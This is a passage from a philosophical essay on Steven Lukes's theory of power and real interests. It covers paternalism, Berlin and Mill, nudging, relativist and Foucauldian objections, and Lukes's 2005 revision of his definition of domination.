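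Roberts sees the main obstacle as a conflict between two things that workers had good reason to care about, freedom and day-to-day survival. A Russian worker who fought the tsar risked his job, his home and his life for something uncertain and distant. If he stayed out of the fight, he was not necessarily mistaken about anything. An organiser who urged him to put freedom first was asking him to give more weight to an interest he already had, not assigning him a new one.

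Roberts thinks organisers cannot avoid distinguishing people's interest in freedom from their other interests, but he sees two dangers in doing so. Organisers may forget that people want freedom so that they can get on with their lives, and start to treat it as the purpose of life. They may also come to believe that only one political position is correct and that every departure from it is a form of submission. He would like social theorists to spend less time on what people believe and more on who can do what to whom, and what harm or loss results.

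This convincingly explains why a Gary resident might curse US Steel at home and say nothing in public. It explains little about the resident who has grown up with the smoke and doesn't mind it, since he isn't weighing clean air against anything.

In *Marxism as Idealism?*, a reply to Roberts, Jensen Suther defends Lukács and the idea of class consciousness. He takes class consciousness to mean knowing what one's own interest in freedom would require, and denies that it is a doctrine for intellectuals to impose on workers. Workers may begin by demanding a fair day's wages for a fair day's work. Suther follows Marx in thinking that capitalism cannot meet this demand, so workers who pursue it have reason to demand an end to the wages system. On this view, people learn what their freedom requires partly by trying to achieve it and failing. Suther also quotes Marx's remark that "the educator must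 himself be educated", which implies that no group of teachers already has all the answers.

Suther's approach can apply to the contented resident of Gary, who does not mind the smoke but may well mind his daughter's cough. If he tries one remedy after another and then learns that the cough comes from the steelworks, he can arrive at an interest in clean air from a want he already had. This answers Benton's complaint about other-ascription better than relative autonomy does, because it begins with an interest that the resident ascribes to himself.

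Suther also objects to treating freedom as merely a means to private ends. If workers cooperate only because it serves their separate interests, each has a good reason to desert the others as soon as deserting serves those interests better. This is a problem for any movement, but it does not show that the workers are wrong about why they want to be free.

The difficulty is that Suther also claims to know what people will learn. He holds that we learn from failed attempts to live together on equal terms that freedom must be our highest end, and that there is no livable alternative. But people do not usually all draw the same lesson from an experience. After a failed strike, one worker may decide that the wages system has to go, another that the union misled him, and another that he would be better off running a shop. If Suther counts only the first as having learned something, he ascribes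 to the other two an interest they do not recognise. If he counts all three, they have reached their own conclusions, but two of them do not aim to abolish the wages system.

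## Paternalism: from naming someone's interests to acting on them

*Paternalism* means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Suppose a union organiser thinks that a worker who gives up on the movement and opens a shop is wrong about his interests. She may be right, but that would not entitle her to padlock the shop. Critics who accuse radical theories of power of paternalism often treat a judgement like hers as if it were already interference.

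### Three claims in one accusation

The accusation runs together three claims about a person B:

1. B is mistaken about B's own interests.
2. The critic knows better than B does.
3. Somebody may therefore override B.

The claims that B is mistaken and that the critic knows better are diagnostic. The further claim that somebody may override B is about intervention, and it does not follow from the diagnosis alone.

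Hardly anyone denies that people can be mistaken about their interests. In *How Are Ideologies False?* (2025), Brian Leiter notes that people may misjudge either what is good for them in itself or how to get it. The Gary father who does not connect his daughter's cough with the steelworks is mistaken about means, and a doctor can correct him with ordinary evidence. If he instead thinks that health is unimportant, the doctor needs a standard of what is good for people, which the father may not accept.

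B can be mistaken without the critic knowing any better, just as early smokers and their doctors were both wrong about tobacco. A critic may also see that something is bad for B without knowing what would be good. Sally Haslanger (2021) similarly argues in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* that nobody needs a complete theory of justice to know that slavery is wrong.

Knowing a person's interests better than they do does not give anyone permission to act on that knowledge. A patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon knows they need it. To justify operating anyway, the surgeon would have to show that forced surgery would do more good than harm, that no gentler approach would work, and that the surgeon has the right to make the decision. Some goods, such as friendship, cannot be forced on a person, so an attempt to impose them would fail even the first of these conditions.

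A government can override people's preferences without thinking them mistaken about their own interests. A smoke ordinance overrides the resident of Gary who prefers to leave the mill alone, but the city can justify it by the harm smoke does to his neighbours' lungs. A radical diagnosis also faults the party exercising power, so the obvious remedy is often to restrain that party. A law that forced US Steel to publish its chimney emissions would override the company and leave the resident to make up his own mind.

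Haslanger distinguishes similar questions: whether a critic's complaint is justified, whether the critic can get others to see that it is, and what everyone together should do about it. A society can rarely satisfy every justified complaint at once, so even a critic who is right may lose the vote. Keeping these questions separate also means that opposing paternalism gives someone a reason not to override B, but doesn't show that B is right.

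### Berlin's warning about the real self

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how claims about people's real interests can lead to tyranny. The process starts with the harmless wish to be one's own master. Anyone who has struggled with a bad temper can feel divided between a self that commands and one that needs to be controlled. Philosophers have identified the commanding self with reason and called it the "real" one. Some then took the real self to be something larger than the individual, such as a church, a nation or a state. Whoever speaks for that larger body can then coerce its members and tell them that they are obeying their real selves.

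Berlin thought it sometimes justifiable to coerce people for their own good, making them serve a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. This implies at most that they would not resist if they were as rational and well informed as the person coercing them. He objected to the further claim that they have already chosen the goal in some hidden part of themselves. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what X would choose if X were different with what X actually chooses. The coercer can then say that X was not coerced, because X willed it.

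This distinction has practical consequences. If health officials admit that they are quarantining a man against his will, they have a reason to release him as soon as they can, and perhaps to pay his lost wages. They have no such reason if they believe that he has really chosen to stay. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the Oxford page on *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that there can be perfectly adequate grounds for curtailing freedom, but that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

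Lukes's test comes close to the formula that alarmed Berlin, since it identifies B's real interests with what B would choose under other conditions. The test is harmless as long as nobody treats what B would choose as what B has chosen. A researcher who says that a contented resident of Gary would choose clean air is only making a prediction, but a mayor who counts that resident as having voted for it commits the impersonation Berlin warned about.

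### Lukes's two answers of 1974

Lukes faced this problem when he asked whether A can exercise power over B in B's real interests. Suppose a man pours away his sister's whisky over her furious objections, and five years later she is sober and glad he did. Lukes considered two ways to describe such a case.

One answer is that the brother exercised "short-term power" over her, which ended when she recognised her real interests. Lukes calls such power "self-annihilating". The other answer is that she had a real interest in her own autonomy. All or most successful control over someone who objects violates that interest, so the brother's control could not have been in her real interests, however well it turned out.

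Lukes was attracted to the answer based on autonomy, which he described as an anarchist defence against paternalism. But he thought it would turn all or most influence into power, because it implies a conflict of interests wherever somebody resists. It would put the brother in the same category as a blackmailer. So Lukes leaned towards saying that the power ends once B recognises B's real interests. He saw that this could seem to provide "a paternalist licence for tyranny", since any tyrant can predict that his subjects will thank him one day. Lukes's safeguard was the test, which leaves it to B to identify B's real interests.

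The safeguard makes B the final judge of B's interests, but it leaves open who may act before B has judged. The brother has to act tonight on a forecast of what his sister will say in five years. Even if the forecast comes true, she may think he had no right to be in her kitchen. Patients have sued surgeons over successful operations they never consented to, and a patient can consistently be glad of the result and angry that the surgeon operated without consent.

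Lukes at least avoids the impersonation. He says that the brother exercises power for as long as his sister objects, even though he is serving her real interests. This doesn't fit easily with Lukes's 1974 definition, on which A exercises power over B only by acting against B's interests, so he has to count her present preferences as interests too. The adjustment is worth making because, if only real interests counted, the brother would have exercised no power at all, and Berlin's coercer would have said the same of himself.

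We can give a better answer if people have many interests that can conflict, as Lukes later emphasised. The brother set back his sister's interest in running her own life but advanced her interest in her health. We can ask whether the gain was worth the loss without deciding that only one of these interests was real. Her gratitude is then good evidence that he helped her, but it does not show that he never interfered.

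### Hay's ivory tower and Mill's wives

The political scientist Colin Hay worried more about condescension than about tyrants. In a 1997 passage that Lukes quotes, Hay complains that under the theory, the ordinary person is "an ideological dupe" who cannot perceive her own interests, while an enlightened academic sees them clearly from a "perch in the ivory tower".

Hay hoped that people with different values could share an analysis of who has power and where it lies, and keep their moral disagreements separate. Lukes and Haglund reply that every conception of power is interpreted from some moral and political viewpoint, including any that its author offers as purely analytic. If they are right, nobody can say from a neutral position that B is mistaken about B's own interests. But judging that B is mistaken still doesn't give anyone permission to act on that judgement, just as a reviewer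 can call a film worthless without asking anyone to ban it.

Lukes's main reply to the charge of condescension is Mill's account of how women came to see submission as their ideal. In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill argued that men wanted women to be willing slaves, not just obedient ones, so they used "the whole force of education" where other slave-owners relied on fear.

Mill also described what kept this education effective. He wrote that women lived in a "chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined". In his account, women were naturally attracted to men, a wife depended on her husband for every privilege and pleasure, and she could generally obtain social standing only through him. Mill thought it would have been a miracle if being attractive to men had not become the guiding aim of a girl's upbringing. Men then taught women that meekness was a large part of being attractive.

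Mill is a very good example for Lukes because he was also one of the best-known opponents of paternalism. Berlin quotes his view that the mistakes people make against advice do far less harm than letting others constrain them for their own good. Mill evidently thought that many women were mistaken about their interests and that he could see how this had happened. But he did not conclude that someone should take charge of them, and in 1867 he asked Parliament to give them the vote.

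So a person can consistently accept the diagnosis and oppose intervention. It is less clear whether Mill escapes Hay's other complaint, since he was still a man telling women that their masters had created their ideals. But his account does not require women to be stupid, because any intelligent person whose income and reputation depended on one man would study how to please him. Lukes cites a modern parallel from the philosopher Susan Bordo, who argues that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know exactly what they are doing, and are not "dopes" for noticing that their culture rewards it.

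But the more this defence relies on bribery and intimidation to explain women's submission, the less Mill needs the claim that men had shaped what women wanted. A wife who acts meekly because she cannot risk a quarrel may still want her own way, just as her husband does. The third dimension of power requires that her desires themselves be shaped, and Mill attributes that shaping to education. This is also the part of his account most likely to sound condescending to a woman who received that education.

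### The critical dilemma

Mill had grown up in the society he was criticising, so he could hardly claim to be judging it from outside, but he might also have absorbed its errors. Haslanger calls this difficulty the "critical dilemma". A critic who judges a society by values from outside it risks paternalism or, in a phrase she quotes from the philosopher Axel Honneth, "even despotism", while one who uses only the values that people there already hold may be unable to weaken an ideology that has shaped those values. In Mill's Britain, all the moralities told women that their duty was to live for others, and a critic who accepted this could ask little more of husbands than that they be kinder.

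One popular way to avoid paternalism is *immanent critique*, which looks for contradictions within a society's own ideas and practices and leaves its members to resolve them. For instance, a society that praises people for winning cannot give everyone the self-respect it attaches to victory. Haslanger puts more weight on consciousness raising, in which people in a similar position compare their experiences and come to see them in a new way. She does not think every group that does this ends up with a justified complaint, and others still have to weigh a justified complaint against competing claims.

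In *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, the philosopher Pablo Gilabert values immanent critique but doubts that it can do without outside standards. Feminists and white supremacists can both point to contradictions in their society. Critics who side with the feminists rely on a view about what is good or just, and Gilabert thinks they should state and defend it. He also holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, which seems to lead directly to despotism.

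He avoids it by judging criticism in four separate ways: whether it is true, whether the critic is justified in believing it, whether the critic addresses people with proper consideration, and whether it is likely to move them. A statement can pass any of these tests and fail the others. A Victorian preacher who said that tobacco ruined the body because God disliked it was right about the harm but had no good reason to believe in it. A doctor who calls a smoker an idiot may be right and well informed, but is not being considerate. An effective cigarette advertisement moves people even though it misleads them.

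Honneth's worry about despotism concerns how critics treat people and does not show that outside standards are false. Gilabert thinks critics should offer their views about other people's good as hypotheses for everyone to discuss as equals. He applies the same restraint to policy. If alienated work is bad for workers, society should give them real options for better work but not force them to take it.

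Considerate address alone would not support that restraint, because a courteous official can still send people to a labour camp. Gilabert's case against forcing people rests on four reasons for respecting *self-determination*, people's control over the terms on which they live:

- People have a moral right to set those terms.
- They usually know better than others what benefits them.
- Shaping one's own life is itself part of a good life.
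- People are readier to sustain arrangements that they helped to make.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. People usually know best, but this is a generalisation and doesn't protect B when the critic really does know better. The point about sustaining arrangements depends on how people happen to react. The moral right and the value of shaping one's own life apply even if the critic is never wrong, so any firm barrier between diagnosis and intervention has to rest on those two.

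### Nudging

In a preface that Circus Bazaar magazine published in 2025, Lukes discusses *nudging*, a form of influence that seems designed to get around this barrier. Nudging means steering people's choices by arranging their surroundings, without removing options, imposing significant costs or changing their incentives. An employer nudges the staff by enrolling everyone in a pension scheme and letting them opt out. Many people who would never have got round to joining then stay enrolled because they don't get round to opting out.

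Defenders say that nudges help people make better decisions by their own standards and avoid errors, risks and procrastination. The pension example supports them, because many workers say they mean to save but don't. The employer therefore need not claim to know better than the workers what they should want. A worker who disagrees can opt out by filling in a form, so if this overrides anyone, it does so very mildly.

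Critics object that nudges bypass people's judgement by exploiting biases in their thinking, often without their noticing. Lukes also reports the worry that nudging favours governments, corporations and employers, since they do most of it. The inertia that keeps workers in a good pension fund would keep them just as reliably in one with excessive fees, so we need a view of their interests to judge whether a nudge serves them.

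Neither of Lukes's 1974 answers deals well with this. Both were about a B whose wants differ from A's, and the autonomy-based answer condemns control only when B objects or resists. A worker who has not noticed the default does neither. The 2025 preface counts the capacity to secure people's compliance as power, whoever benefits, so the employer plainly has power over the staff. We can then ask whether that power is objectionable.

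Berlin would probably have said that it is, because he thought that pushing people towards goals that the reformer sees and they may not treats them as objects without wills of their own, even when it makes them happier. That objection seems too harsh for a pension default that the employer explains in a letter, since workers who read the letter can see the goal and decide whether they share it. It applies better to a default that would stop working if anyone explained it. An employer who doesn't want to steer anyone could instead make each worker tick "yes" or "no", though this would cause some irritation.

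In 1974, Lukes had found it difficult to say whether even rational persuasion is a form of power. The persuader causes B to think differently, which looks like power, but B accepts the reasons for herself, which suggests otherwise. Lukes saw no way to resolve this. A hidden nudge is easier to classify because it offers B no reasons to accept.

The preface mentions an alternative called "boosting", which means teaching people simple skills, such as how to understand risks and probabilities, so that they make better decisions. Lukes cites research by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others reporting that such teaching can outperform nudges. Boosting fits Gilabert's reasons for self-determination much better than nudging does, because it leaves people to run their own lives and helps them do it well. But it helps only people whose problem is poor reasoning. A course in probability might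 do a lot for a worker who underestimates how long he will live, but it would have done little for a wife in Mill's Britain who already correctly understood what would happen to her if she displeased her husband.

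## Relativist objections

Mill criticised Victorian marriage using values that many of his contemporaries did not share. A wife in 1869 might have understood how the law and her lack of income tied her to her husband, but still believed, as her church taught, that a good wife obeys. Mill would have said she was wrong, whereas a relativist would say that she and Mill judged by different standards and that nothing makes his better than hers.

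Relativists may object to radical theories of power on any of three grounds. The first is that the wife sincerely agrees with the arrangement, and Mill has mistaken a difference in values for an effect of power. The second is that any statement about her interests expresses the morality of whoever makes it, so whether her husband has power over her depends on whom we ask. The third is that power has formed everybody, including Mill, so it makes no sense to ask what she would choose without it. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

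### Sincere agreement on other values

Lukes raised the cultural objection himself in 1974, when he asked whether people who accept orthodox communism or caste might genuinely hold different values. An observer who assumes that they don't may be attributing the values of one culture to the members of another. If the objection succeeds for a particular society, power did not produce the consent found there, but it may still have produced consent in other societies.

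Lukes answered with evidence of disagreement, such as the attempts of low castes to climb the hierarchy or leave it. But such evidence can't settle cases in which people really agree, and those are the cases that distinguish his theory. The third dimension of power is supposed to produce sincere agreement, so a woman's sincere belief in obedience, learned from childhood, could still be a product of power. A modern reader's finding the belief strange does not show that it is.

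It doesn't help much to say that a belief is part of someone's culture. In a passage that Lukes quotes, the sociologist Barrington Moore objects to the idea that cultures continue by inertia. He argues that each generation has to learn its values afresh, and that people make sure of this by bullying, jailing and bribing one another as well as by teaching. We can therefore ask of any tradition who does the teaching and what happens to those who refuse to learn. However, Moore's point applies just as well to values that critics of domination like. The French state made schooling compulsory in the 1880s partly to turn children into good republicans, and it could punish parents who kept them at home. Such pressure is a reason to examine a value more closely, but it does not show that the value is bad for the people who hold it.

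Some theorists try to avoid an outside standard by appealing to legitimacy. The political scientist Ian Shapiro points out that armies, firms and sports teams all have hierarchies, and he reserves "domination" for the illegitimate exercise of power. Lukes replies that if legitimacy depends on prevailing norms and beliefs, this definition misses every case in which the dominated regard their masters as legitimate. A king who persuaded his subjects that God had appointed him would then no longer count as dominating them.

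Lukes's own test does not assume that people will choose equality. If villagers who are free of their landlord's power still prefer to defer to him, then deference is in their interests by this test. The conditions of the test are more open to the charge of ethnocentrism. Lukes's example of relative autonomy was democratic participation, but a community that values the guidance of elders may think that people judge worst when they are alone in a voting booth. In 2005, Lukes asked whether standards of good reasoning and mature judgement vary between cultures. He mentioned the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea of a "massive central core" of human thinking that has no history, but did not claim to have settled the matter.

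The best reply to relativists is to set weaker conditions for treating people's choices as evidence of their real interests. A villager who trusts the elders' opinion more than his own still has a reason to want to know whether they are lying to him and whether they would beat him for disagreeing. Requiring that people be free from deceit and threats therefore presupposes much less about the good life than requiring a secret ballot. But choices made under these weaker conditions are also weaker evidence, because people who are neither deceived nor threatened may still never have heard of any other way to live.

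In its stronger form, the objection is that nobody may ever judge another culture's values. This would rule out criticism of slavery wherever slave-owners and slaves accepted it. It is also hard to defend on relativist grounds, because the rule that outsiders should not judge is itself a value that many cultures have rejected. In practice, the cultural objection is weakest where coercion is obvious. Lukes notes that hardly anyone now doubts that slavery, serfdom and apartheid were forms of domination, partly because they were so openly coercive.

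### Interests and the observer's morality

Suppose two observers of Gary in 1955 agree on every fact about the smoke, the wages and the conduct of US Steel. One thinks a steady wage makes up for damaged lungs, and concludes that the company served the residents' interests. The other thinks nothing does. Lukes's 1974 definition ties power to harm, so the second observer must say that US Steel exercised power over the residents, and the first must deny it. This is odd because who has power seems like a question for political science, but here the answer depends on a moral disagreement.

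Lukes's test is meant to prevent this by letting the residents decide. Some critics of *Power: A Radical View* thought the test assumed that people always pursue their interests once power stops interfering with them. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981), an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, corrects them by pointing out that, on Lukes's account, people may freely act against their interests but cannot have interests unconnected to what they would autonomously prefer. A smoker can freely light a cigarette although he would, on reflection, rather have given up. The values that matter are thus mainly the smoker's, but the observer's values still affect the judgment because the observer chooses the conditions under which the smoker's preference counts.

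Lukes accepted that both the definition of power and every use of the concept depend on value-assumptions, which the people who use it may not acknowledge. In 2005 he added that we can't compare how much power people have without judging which outcomes matter. Most people would say that a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can impose only a wide range of lesser sentences. That is surely right, but only because we think death is much worse than prison.

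If the moral objection succeeds, it shows that nobody can describe domination from a morally neutral position, but not that all descriptions are equally good. To reach that further conclusion, a relativist must also show that no moral view has better support than its rivals, and disagreement alone doesn't show this. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* reports that Lukes made the same point in an essay on relativism, where he argued that when people's moral principles conflict, some of them may still be mistaken. Value-laden terms also don't prevent research. "Injury" is value-laden because it implies that something bad has happened to someone, but a doctor can still find out whether a fall caused one.

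### What it means for a concept to be essentially contested

Lukes expressed the role of values by calling power an "essentially contested concept", a term he took from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1955) discussed words such as "democracy", "work of art" and "Christian doctrine", which different groups use in different ways. He observed that even after the groups notice this, each goes on insisting that its own use is the correct or primary one, and supports it with arguments and evidence. By contrast, two people arguing about a "bank" would stop once they discovered that one meant a river bank and the other a bank with cashiers.

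Gallie thought that such concepts express approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently. For example, one person may judge how democratic a country is mainly by its elections, and another by how far ordinary citizens take part in decisions between elections. The concept also has to be open enough to adapt to new circumstances, and each side has to know that others dispute its own use of the concept.

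Power fits this description less well than democracy does. Calling a country democratic is usually praise, but calling a company powerful is neither praise nor blame. It is much easier to see why people would argue indefinitely about "interests" or "domination" than about power.

Soon after Lukes's book came out, Macdonald objected in *Is ‘Power’ Essentially Contested?* (1976) to Lukes's claim that disputes about power arise from the concept itself. As Clarke explained in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts* (1979), Macdonald distinguished disputes within a concept from disputes between the values on which the concept depends, and thought disputes about power were of the second kind. On this view, the two observers of Gary could mean the same thing by "power" and differ only in how they value wages and healthy lungs. In *A Reply to K. I. Macdonald* (1977), Lukes complained that Macdonald had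 called his claim "technically mistaken" and "substantively pernicious" without showing what the mistake was or what harm it did.

Although the two observers will disagree either way, it matters where we locate their disagreement, because Macdonald's distinction supports Hay's hope that people with different values could share an analysis of power. Lukes would answer that a researcher in Gary has already made a value judgement by treating the smoke as worth studying. That is true, but a reader who doesn't share the judgement can still check the finding.

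In other disagreements about power, the two sides may be using different concepts rather than contesting the same one. Haugaard (2010), in *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, argues that the word covers a family of related concepts, among them empowerment, domination and legitimate power, none of them central. The term "family resemblance" comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who noted that games have no one feature in common. Hannah Arendt saw power as the ability to act in concert, while Lukes saw it as the ability to get one's way at others' expense. If Haugaard is right, they were largely describing different things. He denies that this leads to relativism, and it need not, because each concept can have its own standards of correct use.

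In 2005, Lukes saw some merit in this view. He quoted the philosopher Peter Morriss's remark that the CIA does not want to know the same things about a society as a democrat worried about its practices. But he still held that domination is essentially contested, because people who agree on the facts can disagree about what counts as infringing someone's freedom or interests.

### Can a contestable view also be superior?

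Lukes promised at the start of his book to defend the claim that his view was contested and to show that it was superior to its rivals. Critics replied that he could not do both. If no neutral standard can decide between views of power, "superior" seems to mean only that Lukes prefers his own. If his view really is superior, reasonable people should eventually accept it and stop contesting it.

Someone can consistently think that a question is open to reasonable dispute and that they have the better answer. Historians do this when they argue about the causes of the First World War. Gallie's disputants also give arguments and evidence, which would be pointless if nothing could count in favour of one side. But Lukes claimed more than that the question is disputed. In a note he compared his three views of power with rival conceptions of justice, and rejected what he took to be John Rawls's belief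 that there is ultimately one rational conception of justice to discover. If there is no single rational conception of power either, Lukes can't say that every reasonable opponent would have to accept his view.

Lukes can still say that his view of power is better in particular respects. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* notes that he thought we can judge conceptions of power, to some degree, by how accurately they describe things and how much they explain. This works well against the pluralists' one-dimensional view. People in Baltimore had grievances that never reached a vote, and a researcher could find these grievances by asking. A method that leaves them out gives a less accurate picture of the city by anyone's standards.

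Lukes says that his view goes further than the others because it includes the cases they cover and adds cases they miss. This argument works less well for the third dimension, because extra cases count in favour of a view only if they are real cases of power. To show that contented people are victims of power, we need to know their interests, which is what Lukes and the pluralists disagree about.

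We can test a definition of power without settling this. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* holds that any theory of power has to cover certain central cases, including a master's power over a slave. This is a problem for anyone who combines Lukes's 1974 definition with the liberal view that people's interests are whatever they want. If the slave is content, nothing the master makes him do goes against his interests, so the master has no power over him, which is absurd. We can avoid this result by attributing real interests to the slave, as Lukes does, or by leaving interests out of the definition, as Benton did. The example therefore rules out one combination of views, but it doesn't show that Lukes's view is the best of those that remain.

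Another possible way to settle the contest is to ask people who have experienced both ways of life, as Mill proposed for ranking pleasures. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* points out that Marx had a theory of how such judges would emerge. As capitalism's contradictions grew, workers would develop class-consciousness and new ways of living together at the same time, and so would acquire both the autonomy to choose and the experience to choose well. A radical who drops Marx's theory of history has no such reason to expect competent judges to appear. The article also criticises some Marxists for arguing that workers are unbiased because they have no property to protect. It calls this argument "sheer sophistry", because people whom a property system has made poor may have an interest of their own in destroying it.

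### No choice is free of power

The societies in which Mill's judges had lived would also have shaped their opinions. In 1976 Bradshaw raised this objection to Lukes's test. Bradshaw argued that if we have to imagine what B would choose without A's power, and then without the power of anyone who might replace A, we come "ever closer to a ridiculously barren, asocial arena" (quoted in Lukes).

If Bradshaw is right, there is no such thing as what B would choose free of all influence, so real interests cannot be defined that way. This is a good objection to requiring complete autonomy, but Lukes asked only for relative autonomy. We can examine one source of power while leaving the rest of social life in place, as Crenson did when he compared Gary with East Chicago. Residents of both cities had parents, priests and employers, but only Gary depended on a single company.

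Lukes's test survives Bradshaw's objection, but its results depend on which towns are compared. The residents of East Chicago show what people want in a town with several steel companies, not what they would want in a town with no industry. We have no reason to treat one answer rather than the other as unaffected by power.

### Foucault on the subject who chooses

Bradshaw's objection allows that a person exists apart from the influences on them, even if we can never observe that person without those influences. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault seemed to deny this in the 1970s. He argued that power not only forbids things but also produces people with particular habits, desires and ideas of what is normal.

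Foucault's best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The guards can see into every cell from a central tower, but the prisoners can't tell whether anyone is looking. They have to behave as if someone always is, and eventually they supervise themselves, even when the tower is empty. Foucault thought that schools, factories and hospitals work in a similar way. He also wrote about confession, first to priests and later to doctors, through which people learned to think of their sexuality as a truth about themselves that an expert could interpret. The philosopher Sandra Bartky applied the idea of self-supervision to women who check their make-up half a dozen times a day. Lukes quotes her description of such a woman as "a self-policing subject".

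If power forms the person who chooses, then taking power away does not reveal what she really wants, because without it she would not exist as a person who chooses. This would defeat any standard of real interests that depends on a choice made independently of power. It would not help the pluralists, because the preferences they counted in New Haven would also be products of power and would have no more authority than the ones Lukes imagined. The political theorist Barry Hindess concluded that, if Foucault is right, we should give up the ideal of a society whose members are free of power's negative effects.

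One of Lukes's replies is that Foucault described how institutions were designed, not how they worked. Foucault himself called the Panopticon a mechanism "reduced to its ideal form", without obstacles or resistance. The philosopher Amy Allen observes that Foucault's historical studies of this period contain no detailed account of how prisoners, patients or schoolchildren fought back. The criticism is fair, because the plans for a prison show what the architect hoped would happen to the inmates, and we need to talk to the inmates to find out whether it did.

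Lukes also points out that Foucault changed his mind. In the early 1980s Foucault wrote that power is exercised only over free subjects, and he came to distinguish ordinary attempts to influence people from "states of domination", in which one side has hardly any room to act. He said the aim should be to minimize domination. This change does not prove that his earlier view was false, but Lukes adds that the earlier view would have made resistance unintelligible and left Foucault without a basis for his own political criticism. If nobody can be more or less free, he would have had no grounds for arguing that a prison should be closed, for example.

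The most important reply is that the striking claim, without its rhetoric, is just that people learn their roles and standards from the society around them, which any sociologist would accept. It does not follow that they can't use what they have learned to judge that society. Someone who learned to read from a priest can read a pamphlet against the Church. Lukes cites a less obvious case from Susan Bordo, who notes that a woman may take up weight training to get a fashionable figure and find that her new muscles give her the confidence to assert herself at work.

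Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist influenced by Foucault, compared two schools in Connecticut. One served a poor, largely black neighbourhood, and its teachers stressed obedience, partly to protect the children from the dangers of the street. The other served a wealthy white suburb, and its pupils helped to make the rules and learned to argue with authority. Hayward argued that social norms limited what people could do just as much in the suburb, where breaking them brought punishments at least as severe. Lukes replied that norms can liberate as well as constrain, and that a norm of questioning the rules gives children freedoms that a norm of obedience does not. They returned to these issues in *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), a dialogue on power, social structure and human agency.

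Both of them have a point. The suburban children did not choose to become confident, any more than the others chose to become obedient. But saying only that power formed both groups leaves out the difference between them, which a parent choosing a school would want to know.

### Taylor and the food of one's childhood

The philosopher Charles Taylor offers a way to distinguish domination from other cultural influences. He points out that we generally come to like the foods we ate as children. Our culture shaped this taste and we had no say in it, but it would be silly to say that our culture dominates us by making us fond of rice or potatoes. In the passage Lukes quotes, Taylor says that we should speak of domination only when an influence goes against some desire, purpose, aspiration or interest of the person it affects. If we applied the word to everything that forms us, it would "lose all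 useful profile".

This shows that power may have shaped everyone who makes choices without wronging all of them, so Foucault's starting point does not imply that domination is everywhere.

But Taylor's distinction cannot tell us what a person's interests are, because we need to know them before we can apply it. Suppose a soft-drinks company supplies a school so generously that the children grow up disliking water. The company frustrated no earlier desire for water, just as most of us had no earlier desire to avoid potatoes. The cases differ because the drinks rot the children's teeth. To call this domination, we have to say that children have an interest in healthy teeth even if none of them has ever thought about it. We can wait for confirmation of that interest, since anyone whose teeth have rotted will want the toothache to stop, but a woman who has learned to value obedience may never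 have a comparable experience to confirm that obedience is against her interests.

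## What Lukes changed in 2005 and afterwards

Lukes quoted Taylor's remark about childhood food in 2005, while correcting his own definition of domination. He reprinted the 1974 text partly because he thought its mistakes were instructive and easy to see in so short a book. In the new chapters, he called its definition of power "entirely unsatisfactory" and discussed its faults.

### The errors Lukes admitted

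In 1974, Lukes said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. He later thought that this was a mistake because it defined power by its exercise, when power is an ability that people can have without using it. A judge who can send people to prison still has that power on a day when she acquits everyone.

The definition also equated having power over people with harming them. Lukes now listed kinds of power that can benefit the people subject to them, such as that of parents, teachers, therapists, sports coaches and orchestra conductors. A conductor exercises power over a violinist when she plays softly because he tells her to, but he isn't oppressing her.

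Lukes's other main regret was treating each person's interests as a single thing, which power either served or harmed. US Steel, for example, paid its workers in Gary but also damaged their lungs. If a steelworker has only one overall interest, we have to decide whether the job was good for him on balance before we can say whether the company had power over him. We can avoid this by allowing that he has several interests, and saying that the company served his interest in a wage but harmed his interest in his health.

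Lukes concluded that the book had defined "the securing of compliance to domination", a narrower topic than its "snappy title" suggested.

### Power as a capacity

On the new account, power is the capacity to bring about significant outcomes. Lukes says an agent's power is greater if it covers more issues and works in a wider range of circumstances. It is also greater if it has important unintended effects, or if the agent can get results without acting.

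Treating power as a capacity makes it easier to describe US Steel's silence about the smoke. In 1974 Lukes had to call the company's inaction an exercise of power, which sounds strained. He could now say that the company had power and did not need to use it. The evidence is no easier to find, though, because identifying an unused capacity depends on knowing what would have happened if someone had challenged the company.

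Power *over* others is the more specific ability to secure people's compliance, willing or unwilling, by constraining their choices. Lukes defines *domination* more narrowly still, as power over others that impedes them from living "as their own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he took from the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza.

Spinoza wrote that one man can have another in his power by tying him up, disarming him, frightening him, or doing him such favours that the other would rather please his benefactor than himself. He thought that fear and favours control the mind only while the fear or hope lasts. A man can also control another's judgment, he added, by deceiving him. This is close to the third dimension of power, and it may last longer than fear because the deceived man does not know he has anything to escape.

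Lukes was unsure how to classify paternalism. He suggested that a seat-belt law might be a helpful form of power, or might be domination justified because some drivers "just need to be dominated". The answer depends on whether we count a driver's momentary wish to be left alone or his wish to survive the trip.

### Judgment and nature

Lukes argues that a person's freedom depends partly on whether their preferences are their own. He allows that someone can willingly follow tradition and still be the author of their life. Many people instead think of freedom as the absence of interference, so that anyone who can do what they prefer is free, however they came to have their preferences.

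Lukes uses "judgment" to mean two abilities. One is reasoning, which others can damage by encouraging wishful thinking, exploiting people's difficulty with statistics, or presenting a question in a misleading way. He notes that teams of public relations experts now make a living from these errors in reasoning. The other is practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, the ability to apply general principles to particular circumstances. People develop it by making decisions.

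Lukes's example of stifled practical wisdom is the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald treats his wife as a charming child who cannot be trusted with money, but she has secretly raised a loan to pay for the journey that saved his life. Torvald dominates Nora by giving her almost nothing to decide, even though there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

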